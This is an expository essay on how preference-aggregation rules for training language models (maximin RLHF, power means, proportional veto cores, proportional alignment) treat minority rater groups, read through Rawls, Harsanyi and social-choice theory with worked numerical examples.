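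Lundgard separates a theory's measure, the kind of benefit it distributes, from its rule, the way it distributes that benefit. MaxMin-RLHF has a rule like Rawls's but uses fitted rewards as its measure. Rawls compares people's shares of primary goods, which are things anyone would want whatever their aims, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth. He ignores how much satisfaction people get from these goods because he doubts that people could agree on how to estimate it. People can check incomes publicly, but separately fitted rewards don't share a common scale.

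Lundgard explains that Sen and other critics object to using primary goods as the measure because two people with the same resources can be in very different positions if one of them has a disability. These critics would measure capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be. For example, if a model gives everyone the same answer with a diagram that has no text description, everyone has received the same resource, but a blind user can't use the diagram. That user's ratings might reveal the problem, while a count of resources would not. This is a reason to consider raters' preferences, but it doesn't show that the strength of a preference is a good measure of need.

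### Groups that are hard to please

If society compares people by their satisfaction, someone who can enjoy only champagne has a claim to more money than someone who is happy with beer. Philosophers call this the problem of expensive tastes. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made it a central objection to equality of welfare in 1981.

Rawls avoids the problem because he compares shares of primary goods. He assumes that people can adjust their aims to their situation, so someone with a fair share has no further claim just because they are hard to satisfy. Critics reply that people don't choose all their tastes, and that it seems unfair to hold someone responsible for a taste they didn't choose.

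Maximin on rewards has no such safeguard. Suppose two equally large groups rate responses F and G. An easy-going group gives them 0.9 and 0.5, and a demanding group gives them 0.3 and 0.4. Maximin always picks G, so the easy-going group loses 0.4 so that the demanding group can gain 0.1. If the demanding group gave F and G 0.9 and 1.0 instead, it would still prefer G by the same 0.1, but maximin would always pick F. A group therefore gets more power by being dissatisfied with everything, even if it cares no more than others about the choice at hand.

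Some groups have a better reason to be dissatisfied. People who speak a minority dialect may give every response a low score because the model handles their dialect poorly. Their scores would look like the demanding group's, but most people would consider their complaint fair. A developer has to find out why a group's scores are low before deciding whether to act on them.

Other groups are dissatisfied with what other people get. Rawls discusses people who enjoy seeing others with less liberty than themselves. A utilitarian would count their pleasure, even if other people's suffering outweighed it, but Rawls gives it no weight because it depends on violating a principle that everyone would have accepted behind the veil. In his theory, people's interests have a claim only if their aims fit within the limits of justice.

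Suppose the members of one religion give a reward of 0 to responses that insult them, and the members of another give 0 to responses that treat the first religion with respect. Maximin gives these objections equal weight because both rewards are 0. A chatbot's answer rarely takes away anyone's legal liberty, so Rawls's argument doesn't settle the case directly. But it does suggest that a developer should first decide which objections deserve weight, and apply maximin, if at all, only to those.

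### Who are the least advantaged?

Rawls defines the least advantaged by how little they have, not by what they prefer. He suggests counting everyone who has no more income and wealth than an unskilled worker, or everyone who has less than half the median, and admits that any such line is somewhat arbitrary.

Rawls also limits which positions count. Dairy farmers and wheat farmers don't get separate claims, because considering every occupation separately would create a chaos of competing demands. If free trade benefits the least advantaged, workers in a protected industry can't block it merely because their industry would suffer. Sex, race and culture become relevant positions when basic rights depend on them. By this standard, people who face discrimination might have a claim to their own rater group, but people who simply like short answers would not.

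Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006) point out in *Who are the least advantaged?* that Rawls wanted to add up or average benefits within the least advantaged group, and to give that group priority over everyone better off. One member's loss could then be acceptable if other members gained enough. Many writers instead interpret his difference principle as leximin, which gives priority to the single worst-off person.

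A distribution can count as more just even though its poorest person has less, depending on where the cutoff for the least advantaged falls. Suppose the least advantaged are all those with fewer than 10 units of benefit, and society compares total benefit but ignores anything a person has above 10. Three people with 1, 10 and 10 units have a total of 21, and three people with 2, 9 and 9 have 20, so the first distribution counts as more just. Leximin would choose the second because its poorest person has more.

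The result is different if the line moves with the average, so that the least advantaged are all those with less than the average. Tungodden and Vallentyne prove that the principle then can't rank one distribution above another if its poorest person has less, provided that the rankings never run in a circle. The poorest member of this broad group can therefore still override the rest. Tungodden and Vallentyne find more room for trade-offs if the line lies a fixed distance above whatever the poorest person has. With a distance of 5, and counting each person's units only up to the line, a distribution of 1, 5 and 10 units has a total of 12, and one of 2, 2 and 10 has a total of 11. The first distribution ranks higher because the second person's gain of 3 outweighs the poorest person's loss of 1.

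MaxMin-RLHF averages rewards within each group, which makes it similar to Rawls's own version of maximin. But everyone in Rawls's group is badly off, while the least satisfied rater group may include satisfied people.

### Large losses for small gains

Harsanyi objected in 1975 that maximin gives the worst off absolute priority, even when a tiny benefit to them means a large loss for others. Suppose the model can give only A or C. A gives the majority a reward of 1 and the minority 0, while C gives both groups 0.1. Maximin always picks C, so 95 per cent of raters lose 0.9 each so that the other 5 per cent can gain 0.1 each. It would still pick C if C gave both groups only 0.001.

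Rawls considers much the same objection. He admits it seems extraordinary that the justice of a billion-dollar gain for the better off should depend on whether the least favoured gain or lose a penny. He replies that the difference principle isn't meant for such abstract possibilities. He argues that in a competitive economy with equal liberties and fair opportunities, large gains for the better off don't come with such trivial effects on the least favoured. Training and incentives for the more fortunate also raise the prospects of the less fortunate, and wider education tends to reduce great disparities over time.

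This reply gives little help with language models, whatever its merits for an economy, because no labour market or school system links the rewards of different rater groups. A policy can give almost any response to a prompt, and one group may dislike a response slightly while another finds it very useful. Srewa and colleagues' survey experiments showed that large losses for small gains can occur in training, though under a stricter rule than MaxMin-RLHF's.

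### Levelling down and ties

Harsanyi's objection is easy to confuse with the levelling-down objection. A society levels down if it makes some people worse off and benefits nobody. If equality is valuable in itself, levelling down is an improvement in one respect, which many people find absurd. In Harsanyi's cases the worst off do gain, and the dispute is about whether they gain enough to justify what others lose.

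Maximin never prefers levelling down, but it doesn't rule it out. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (Diaz, 2024) compares a system that gives three users scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 with one that gives them 1, 0.8 and 0.1. The first is better for one user and worse for nobody. Maximin ranks the two equally, whereas leximin prefers the first.

Such ties are common when a single failure produces the lowest possible score. Diaz evaluated search systems from a 2021 benchmark by their worst result, and 83 per cent of them tied. Most systems fail completely on at least one query, so their worst score is zero however well they do on the others. Rater groups' average rewards are less likely to match exactly, but ties could become common if a developer judged policies by their least satisfied individual user.

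Rawls also describes a version of his principle that works like leximin, but he thought society would rarely need it. He expected people's prospects to be so closely linked that a significant gain for the better off would almost always offer some way to help the worst off too. But a language model can easily improve for one group without affecting another, for example by giving better answers in a language that only the first group speaks. A KL penalty breaks ties between policies in favour of whichever is closer to the reference policy, even if that policy serves the better-off groups less well.

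### When an objection reports serious harm

Maximin is easiest to defend when a few people object to a serious harm and the others would give up little to prevent it. Suppose a user asks for a joke, and the model can give one that demeans an ethnic minority or one that doesn't. The majority finds the demeaning joke slightly funnier and gives it a reward of 1 and the other joke 0.9. The minority, who make up 5 per cent of the raters, give them 0 and 0.9. Averaging picks the demeaning joke, by 0.95 to 0.9. Maximin picks the other joke, however small the minority's share of the raters.

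In this case, the different lines of argument lead to the same conclusion. Each member of the minority would lose 0.9 from the demeaning joke, while each member of the majority would lose only 0.1 from the other joke, so Otsuka's comparison strongly favours the minority. Rawls's conditions for the maximin rule are also nearly met. With a reward of 0.9 guaranteed, there is little to gain by taking a risk, and the alternative includes an outcome that some people could hardly accept. The minority's objection also doesn't come from an expensive taste or a wish to see other people treated worse.

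With the same rewards, averaging would pick the harmless joke only if the minority made up more than 10 per cent of the raters. Members of a smaller group would suffer just as much from the insult, and it is hard to explain to them why the model should insult them just because there are fewer of them.

But the case depends on the sizes of the losses, which maximin ignores. In the example illustrating Harsanyi's objection, the majority would lose 0.9 each and the minority would gain 0.1, yet maximin gave the minority the same power. Raters also give no reason when they pick one response over another. To reserve this power for serious harm, a developer would have to ask raters what is wrong with a response and whom it would hurt.

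## Can minorities be protected without an unlimited veto?

A developer may want a small group to be able to block a demeaning joke but not everything else it dislikes. Leximin doesn't achieve this, because it only breaks maximin's ties, and minimising the largest regret still lets one group outweigh all the others. Other rules, which cap a group's weight or make its power depend on its size, let small groups block less, but some don't protect the people with the most serious complaints. The calculations below leave out the KL penalty.

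### Mixing the average with the minimum

The variant that Ramesh and colleagues offer to protect average performance combines both aims:

minimise over π: (1 − χ) · (μ₁L₁(π) + … + μₖLₖ(π)) + χ · (maximum over g of L_g(π))

Here L_g(π) is group g's loss under policy π, μ_g is a fixed weight such as the group's share of the raters, and χ is a number from 0 to 1. The equivalent for rewards is to maximise (1 − χ) times the average reward plus χ times the lowest.

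In the running example, 95 per cent of raters give A, B and C rewards of 1, 0 and 0.6, and 5 per cent give them 0, 1 and 0.6. A has an average of 0.95 and a minimum of 0, so it scores 0.95(1 − χ). C scores 0.6 whatever χ is, so it replaces A once χ passes about 0.37.

As in maximin, an imaginary opponent picks group weights, but now it controls only a fraction χ of the total weight. If the opponent gives group g a weight of α_g, the group's total weight is (1 − χ)μ_g + χα_g. With χ at 0.2, the minority's weight can't exceed 0.24, which is less than the 0.4 it needs to block A.

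The next table shows how large a share of the raters a group must be to block a response in three earlier cases. In the last case, the alternative to A gives everyone only 0.1.

| Case | Each majority member loses | Each minority member gains | Averaging | Mixture, χ = 0.2 | Maximin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demeaning joke | 0.1 | 0.9 | over 10% | any size | any size |
| A against C | 0.4 | 0.6 | over 40% | over 25% | any size |
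| A against a poor alternative | 0.9 | 0.1 | over 90% | over 87.5% | any size |

With a modest χ, even a tiny group can block the joke, but the majority keeps A when it would lose a lot by giving it up. Of the rules in this section, this one comes closest to reserving the veto for serious harm. It still needs rewards on a common scale, because the minimum depends on them, but scaling mistakes do less damage than under maximin. A minority that looked almost indifferent got its favourite 98 per cent of the time under maximin, whereas in the mixture it changes nothing unless χ is above 0.98.

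The developer must also know what the groups are. Dividing a group into identical parts doesn't increase its influence on the average if the fixed weights are proportional to group size. But Ramesh and colleagues also allow equal weights, which let a group roughly double its influence by splitting in two.

The adaptive mixture that Srewa and colleagues tested also keeps every group's weight above zero, but a group's weight can be very small. With their settings, a group whose recent reward is 0.5 below another's gets about 150 times as much adaptive weight.

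### Power means

Xiong and Singh use a weighted version of Zhong and colleagues' formula, with the exponent written as p:

(α₁r₁^p + … + αₖrₖ^p)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1

Here r₁ to rₖ are the rewards, and α₁ to αₖ are fixed weights that sum to one and can reflect group size. The table applies the formula to each group's average reward in the running example, with weights of 0.95 and 0.05.

| p | A | C | Majority's reward | Minority's reward |
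| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| −1 | 61% | 39% | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| −5 | 24% | 76% | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| −∞ | 0% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Group size matters at every finite p. At p = −5, for example, shrinking the minority from 5 to 0.1 per cent of the raters would raise the share of A from 24 to 54 per cent.

Power means blend responses, whereas the mixture of average and minimum switches from one response to the other. Blending is a drawback when one of the responses does serious harm. In the joke example, the policy tells the demeaning joke half the time at p = 0 and still 11 per cent of the time at p = −5. Some users are therefore insulted even though the minority's average reward looks respectable.

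The formula also needs positive rewards with a meaningful zero. Xiong and Singh fix the zero by assuming that some known policy gives the same average reward on every objective, which amounts to assuming that everyone is equally satisfied with that policy. As with the mixture, a group gains by splitting only if the weights ignore group size.

Optimizing a power mean used to take a lot of compute, because a developer had to train a new policy for each choice of p. The practical version of Xiong and Singh's algorithm needs almost no further training once the developer has a model for each objective.

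### Limiting the opponent

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, restrict the imaginary opponent directly. They train one model that reads the user's priorities in the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and the opponent chooses which priorities the model is trained on.

The opponent adjusts a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to sets of weights that sum to one and has one parameter for each objective. An objective's average weight is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters. After each batch, the opponent shifts the parameters towards priorities on which the model performs badly, but the parameters must stay between fixed limits, so it can't simply pick the worst case. With two objectives and limits of 0.5 and 5, for example, neither objective's average weight could exceed 5/5.5, or about 91 per cent.

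Lee and colleagues tested the method on two dialogue datasets and a summarisation task. The method offered the best range of trade-offs on most tasks and took 8.95 hours of GPU time, about a tenth of that needed to train a separate model for each set of priorities. The weights apply to objectives such as humour and harmlessness, so the results don't show how the method would treat groups of raters. If each objective stood for a group, the limits would cap each group's average weight during training, however badly the model served that group.

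### The proportional veto core

Moulin, whose limit on veto power appeared earlier, proposed a rule in 1981 under which blocking power depends only on the size of a coalition. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, set out the definition. If there are m options and n voters, a coalition of t voters can strike out

⌈m · t / n⌉ − 1

options, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A coalition blocks an option if all its members prefer some set of other options to it and the coalition can strike out everything outside that set. The proportional veto core consists of the options that no coalition blocks.

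With three options, a 5 per cent minority can strike out ⌈0.15⌉ − 1 = 0 of them. The other 95 per cent can strike out ⌈2.85⌉ − 1 = 2, so they remove B and C, leaving A. If the minority makes up more than a third but less than half of the voters, each side can strike out one option. The minority removes A and the majority removes B, leaving C.

Moulin proved that the core always contains at least one option. It often contains several, so the developer still needs a way to choose. Ianovski and Kondratev propose a procedure called veto by consumption. Every option starts as one unit of food, and each voter eats their least favourite remaining option at the same speed. The last option left wins. If the minority has 40 per cent of the voters in the running example, the majority finishes B first and starts on C. The minority then finishes A while half of C is left, so C wins.

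The core does not require reward models, a common scale or predefined groups. Any set of people who share an objection can act as a coalition, even if they agree about nothing else. Splitting up never helps them and can leave them with fewer vetoes. With 100 options, two coalitions of 5 per cent acting separately can strike out four options each, but together they can strike out nine.

However, rankings don't record how much anyone cares. In the joke example, with only two jokes to choose from, blocking the demeaning one takes more than half the voters under the core, but just over 10 per cent under averaging. The core can therefore give a small group with a serious grievance less protection than averaging does.

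Minorities also get less protection when the model produces more options they object to. A 5 per cent minority can strike out a single demeaning joke in a list of 100, but if 20 are demeaning, it can remove only the worst four.

*Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules* (2018) compares voting rules by the share of voters who can force through a favourite and the share who can block the option they like least. The proportional veto and the Borda count both combine fairly low majority power with high veto power. Since pooled training ranks responses by Borda count, it may already protect minorities better than a simple majority vote.

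### Counting policies instead of responses

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) apply the core to whole policies. They represent each policy as a point in a geometric shape, according to how often it takes each action in each situation. There are infinitely many policies, so they measure a coalition's power by volume within this shape. A coalition with a share s of the people can block a policy if the alternatives that all its members prefer fill more than a fraction 1 − s of the volume.

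In the running example, the possible policies form a triangle whose corners are the policies that always give A, B or C. A 5 per cent minority can block the 5 per cent of the triangle it likes least, which contains every policy that gives it a reward below about 0.17. The majority can block every policy that gives it a reward below about 0.86. The remaining efficient policies give A between 65 and 71 per cent of the time and otherwise give C, the compromise. The minority now gets the compromise about a third of the time, although it couldn't strike out even one response before.

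This is still weak protection against serious harm. When the choice is between two jokes, the only policy in the core selects the demeaning one 95 per cent of the time, because the minority has 5 per cent of the power.

Alamdari and colleagues chose this approach partly because doubling a person's rewards, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change how that person ranks policies. When they compared several rules by how fairly the resulting policies treated people, they preferred quantile fairness to the core. Quantile fairness guarantees that each person ranks the chosen policy above a certain share of all possible policies. Maximizing that guaranteed share applies maximin to ranks instead of rewards, so one person can still keep everyone else from getting a policy they rank higher.

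### Statements from an unlimited supply

A language model can also write an unlimited number of different statements. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, therefore measure a coalition's power by how likely a chosen source, such as a language model, is to produce the statements its members prefer. A coalition T blocks a statement if all its members prefer a set of statements whose total probability exceeds

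1 − |T|/n + ε

where |T|/n is the coalition's share of the people and ε is a small allowance for sampling error. Their method finds a statement that probably no coalition can block:

1. Draw a large number of statements from the source.
2. Pick a person at random and remove that person's least favourite remaining statement.
3. Repeat step 2 until one statement is left.

The number of statements needed doesn't depend on the size of the population, but it grows roughly as 1/ε². For a 95 per cent chance of success, the formula from Chooi and colleagues gives about 10,800 statements when ε is 0.1 and about 1.5 million when it is 0.01. A coalition whose share is no larger than ε can't block anything, so protecting smaller groups takes many more statements. These figures are worst-case guarantees, but Chooi and colleagues prove that no method can greatly improve on the 1/ε² growth.

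Much smaller samples worked well in their experiments. They used GPT-5 mini to play 100 people with different backgrounds, write one statement for each, and rank all 100 statements on each of six political topics. They gave each voting rule only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements. They then calculated the smallest ε at which no coalition could block the winner, so lower figures are better.

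| Rule | Abortion | Healthcare | Policing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 |
| Schulze (a majority-based rule) | 0.0108 | 0.0030 | 0.0040 |
| Most first choices | 0.0865 | 0.0158 | 0.0268 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0082 | 0.0103 |

Picking the statement with the most first choices did worse than picking at random, because many people can love a statement that many others hate. Veto by consumption did best, but the test measured the property it was designed to satisfy. The result shows that small samples are enough to find statements with that property, but not that real people would accept them as common ground.

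Chooi and colleagues also asked a language model to write a compromise itself. This worked well for the mixed population but much less well when all the simulated voters were conservatives. On abortion, a statement written without any information about the voters scored 0.28, compared with 0.18 for a random choice and 0.0013 for veto by consumption (lower is better).

A group's power now depends on the source of the statements, so whoever chooses the source can weaken a group's veto without changing how anyone votes. If a model writes a neutral summary 99 per cent of the time and an insult 1 per cent of the time, a small minority can block the insult. Chooi and colleagues point out that the Schulze rule could choose the insult if a slight majority preferred it and everyone considered the neutral summaries interchangeable. But if half the model's statements insulted the minority, a 5 per cent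 coalition could no longer block all the insults.

### Adjusting how large a group must be

*k-ApprovalVeto* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2025) studies a family of voting rules between majority power and the proportional veto core. Each voter approves their k favourite options and casts k vetoes. An option starts with one point for each approval. Each veto first eliminates any options at the bottom of the voter's ranking that have no points left, then takes a point from the voter's least favourite remaining option.

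In the running example, the minority needs more than half the voters to block A when k = 1, and more than a third when k = 2 or 3. In general, a coalition whose members all rank the same options last can block all of those options if its share of the voters exceeds the number of those options divided by k. For example, a coalition with just over 10 per cent of the voters can block its shared last choice when k is 10, and one with just over 1 per cent can do so when k is 100.

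To measure how much protecting minorities can hurt voters overall, Kizilkaya and Kempe treat voters and options as points in space, with voters closer to the options they prefer. They divide the winner's total distance from all voters by the smallest total for any option. In the worst case, this ratio is 3 when k is 1. With 100 options, it rises to 21 when k is 10 and to 199 when k is 100. These worst cases may be rare, but the majority's guarantee weakens as k grows and small groups gain power.

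At k = 1, the rule can tie two options even when everyone prefers one of them. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi, 2026) fixes this by giving every option a small extra weight. If the weight is small enough for the number of voters, the worst-case ratio doesn't rise.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* is about deciding which options are acceptable rather than picking one winner. Voters rank the options and also say which ones they approve. They can't help block an option they approve, so they can't veto a response they find acceptable just because they like others better.

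The simplest way to strengthen minorities under this rule is to multiply every coalition's power by the same number. Doubling it ensures that no option passes without the approval of at least half the voters, but it also doubles the power of every tiny group. The researchers therefore propose the approval-weighted veto core, which divides the number of objectors by the number who approve the option. If s of n voters object and everyone else approves, the objectors can exclude a fraction s/(n − s) of the options. A 5 per cent minority can thus exclude 5.3 per cent of the options, and a 40 per cent minority can exclude 67 per cent. Like doubling, the approval-weighted veto core requires at least half the voters to approve an option, but it hardly changes the power of small groups.

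Suppose the minority in the running example disapproves of A and everyone approves of C. The minority must make up more than a third of the voters to exclude A under the ordinary version, more than a quarter under the approval-weighted version, and more than a sixth if every coalition's power doubles.

The researchers tested these rules on CoVal, a collection of 319 ethical prompts with four AI responses each. Annotators ranked the responses and could flag any as unacceptable. On 52 prompts, the ordinary version accepted at least one response that fewer than half the annotators approved. On 50 prompts, a simple majority threshold accepted responses that a minority could have blocked under the ordinary version. The approval-weighted core made neither mistake. But with four responses, a minority must still make up more than a fifth of the voters to exclude one, so the results don't show that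 a 5 per cent group would have any protection.

The rule also includes a test that restores a powerful individual veto. If at least one response has every voter's approval, the rule rejects any response that even one voter disapproves of. In the running example, a single objector could exclude A because everyone accepts C. A person who also rejected C would lose this power, so the rule gives people a reason to accept a compromise.

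On 175 of the 319 CoVal prompts, at least one response was acceptable to every annotator, so a developer could often satisfy everyone's stated limits. But flagging a response as unacceptable was optional, so some annotators may not have approved of responses they left unflagged. The rule also gives mild and serious objections equal weight, and the researchers assume that voters answer honestly.

### Giving each group its share of responses

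Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, let a group's size determine how often the model gives its favourite response. Their method satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Monotonicity: a response doesn't become less likely when raters move it up their rankings.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers one response to another, the policy favours it.
- Population-proportional alignment: each group's favourite appears at least a certain fraction α of the time that its size would justify.
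- Population-bounded manipulability: the size of a group limits how often it can get its favourite by lying.

The method needs no group labels. For each response, it finds the rival that beats the response most often and calculates the share of people, u, who still prefer the response to that rival. At most this share of people could have the response as their favourite. The policy then gives each response a probability proportional to its u.

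In the running example, 95 per cent of raters prefer A to either rival, so A's u is 0.95. B and C each have a u of 0.05, because 5 per cent prefer B to A and 5 per cent prefer C to A. After rescaling, the model gives A 90.5 per cent of the time and B and C 4.8 per cent each.

The minority gets an average reward of about 0.08 and can't block A. If the groups were equally large, each response would have a u of 0.5 and appear a third of the time. Each group would then get an average reward of 0.53, although always choosing C would give each 0.6. The axiom depends only on first choices, so the method can miss a compromise that everyone ranks second.

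This makes it a poor rule for a small group with a serious grievance. In the joke example, the model tells the demeaning joke 95 per cent of the time, even though the majority barely prefers it. Conversely, if 5 per cent of raters wanted an abusive response and everyone else ranked it last, the majority couldn't stop the model from producing it about 5 per cent of the time.

Whoever writes the responses can increase a group's influence by duplicating its favourite response. If the list contains two nearly identical versions of B, and raters choose between them at random, each version still has a u of 0.05, so together they appear 9.1 per cent of the time instead of 4.8. Splitting a group of raters doesn't help them, because the method never uses the groups.

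Kim and colleagues prove that a group making up a share w of the population can't raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by lying. This limit is weak for a small group: a 5 per cent group could still reach 52.5 per cent. A tighter limit applies if few people outside the group like its favourite. They also prove that, with M responses, no method based only on pairwise choices can always guarantee an α above 2/M, so with ten responses a group may be sure of no more than a fifth of its proportional share.

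In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the method's recommendations beat a randomly chosen film 60 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for standard RLHF. But at least one group's favourite never appeared under RLHF, while the new method recommended every group's favourite at least 49 per cent as often as the group's size would justify. A tuning parameter moves the policy gradually from proportional shares towards the majority's choice.

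The gains were less consistent for language models. Kim and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model and compared it with direct preference optimisation.

| Task | α, proportional method | α, direct preference optimisation | Win rate, proportional method | Win rate, direct preference optimisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naming a favourite colour | 0.09 | 0.00 | 62% | 86% |
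| Level of expertise | 0.14 | 0.13 | 76% | 77% |
| Writing style | 0.50 | 0.38 | 84% | 85% |

The win rates are against the original model. On the colour task, the model won much less often, while the worst-represented group's share improved only slightly. On the expertise task, the two methods hardly differed. GPT-4.1 judged which group each answer suited on the two text tasks, and Kim and colleagues say that its errors obscured the effect of their tuning parameter.

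### Separate models for separate groups

Ramesh and colleagues name the user's group in the prompt, which lets each group get its own answers. They prove that if the policy can respond freely to each prompt, the best policy for the worst-off group is also best for every other group.

The developer must know which group each user belongs to, or let users state their preferences. Dividing users into smaller groups can then give them answers that suit them better, until there is too little data to learn what each group wants. Training many models is expensive, as Xiong and Singh point out, but a single model that takes the user's priorities as input avoids most of that cost.

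Separate models don't help when one group's outputs affect another. The minority could choose a model that never tells demeaning jokes, but the majority's model could still write them for people to share at work or online. The people insulted would no longer have any say over the model that produced the insult. Some outputs, such as a public statement or a summary of a town meeting, also have to be the same for everyone, so the groups still need a rule for choosing one version.
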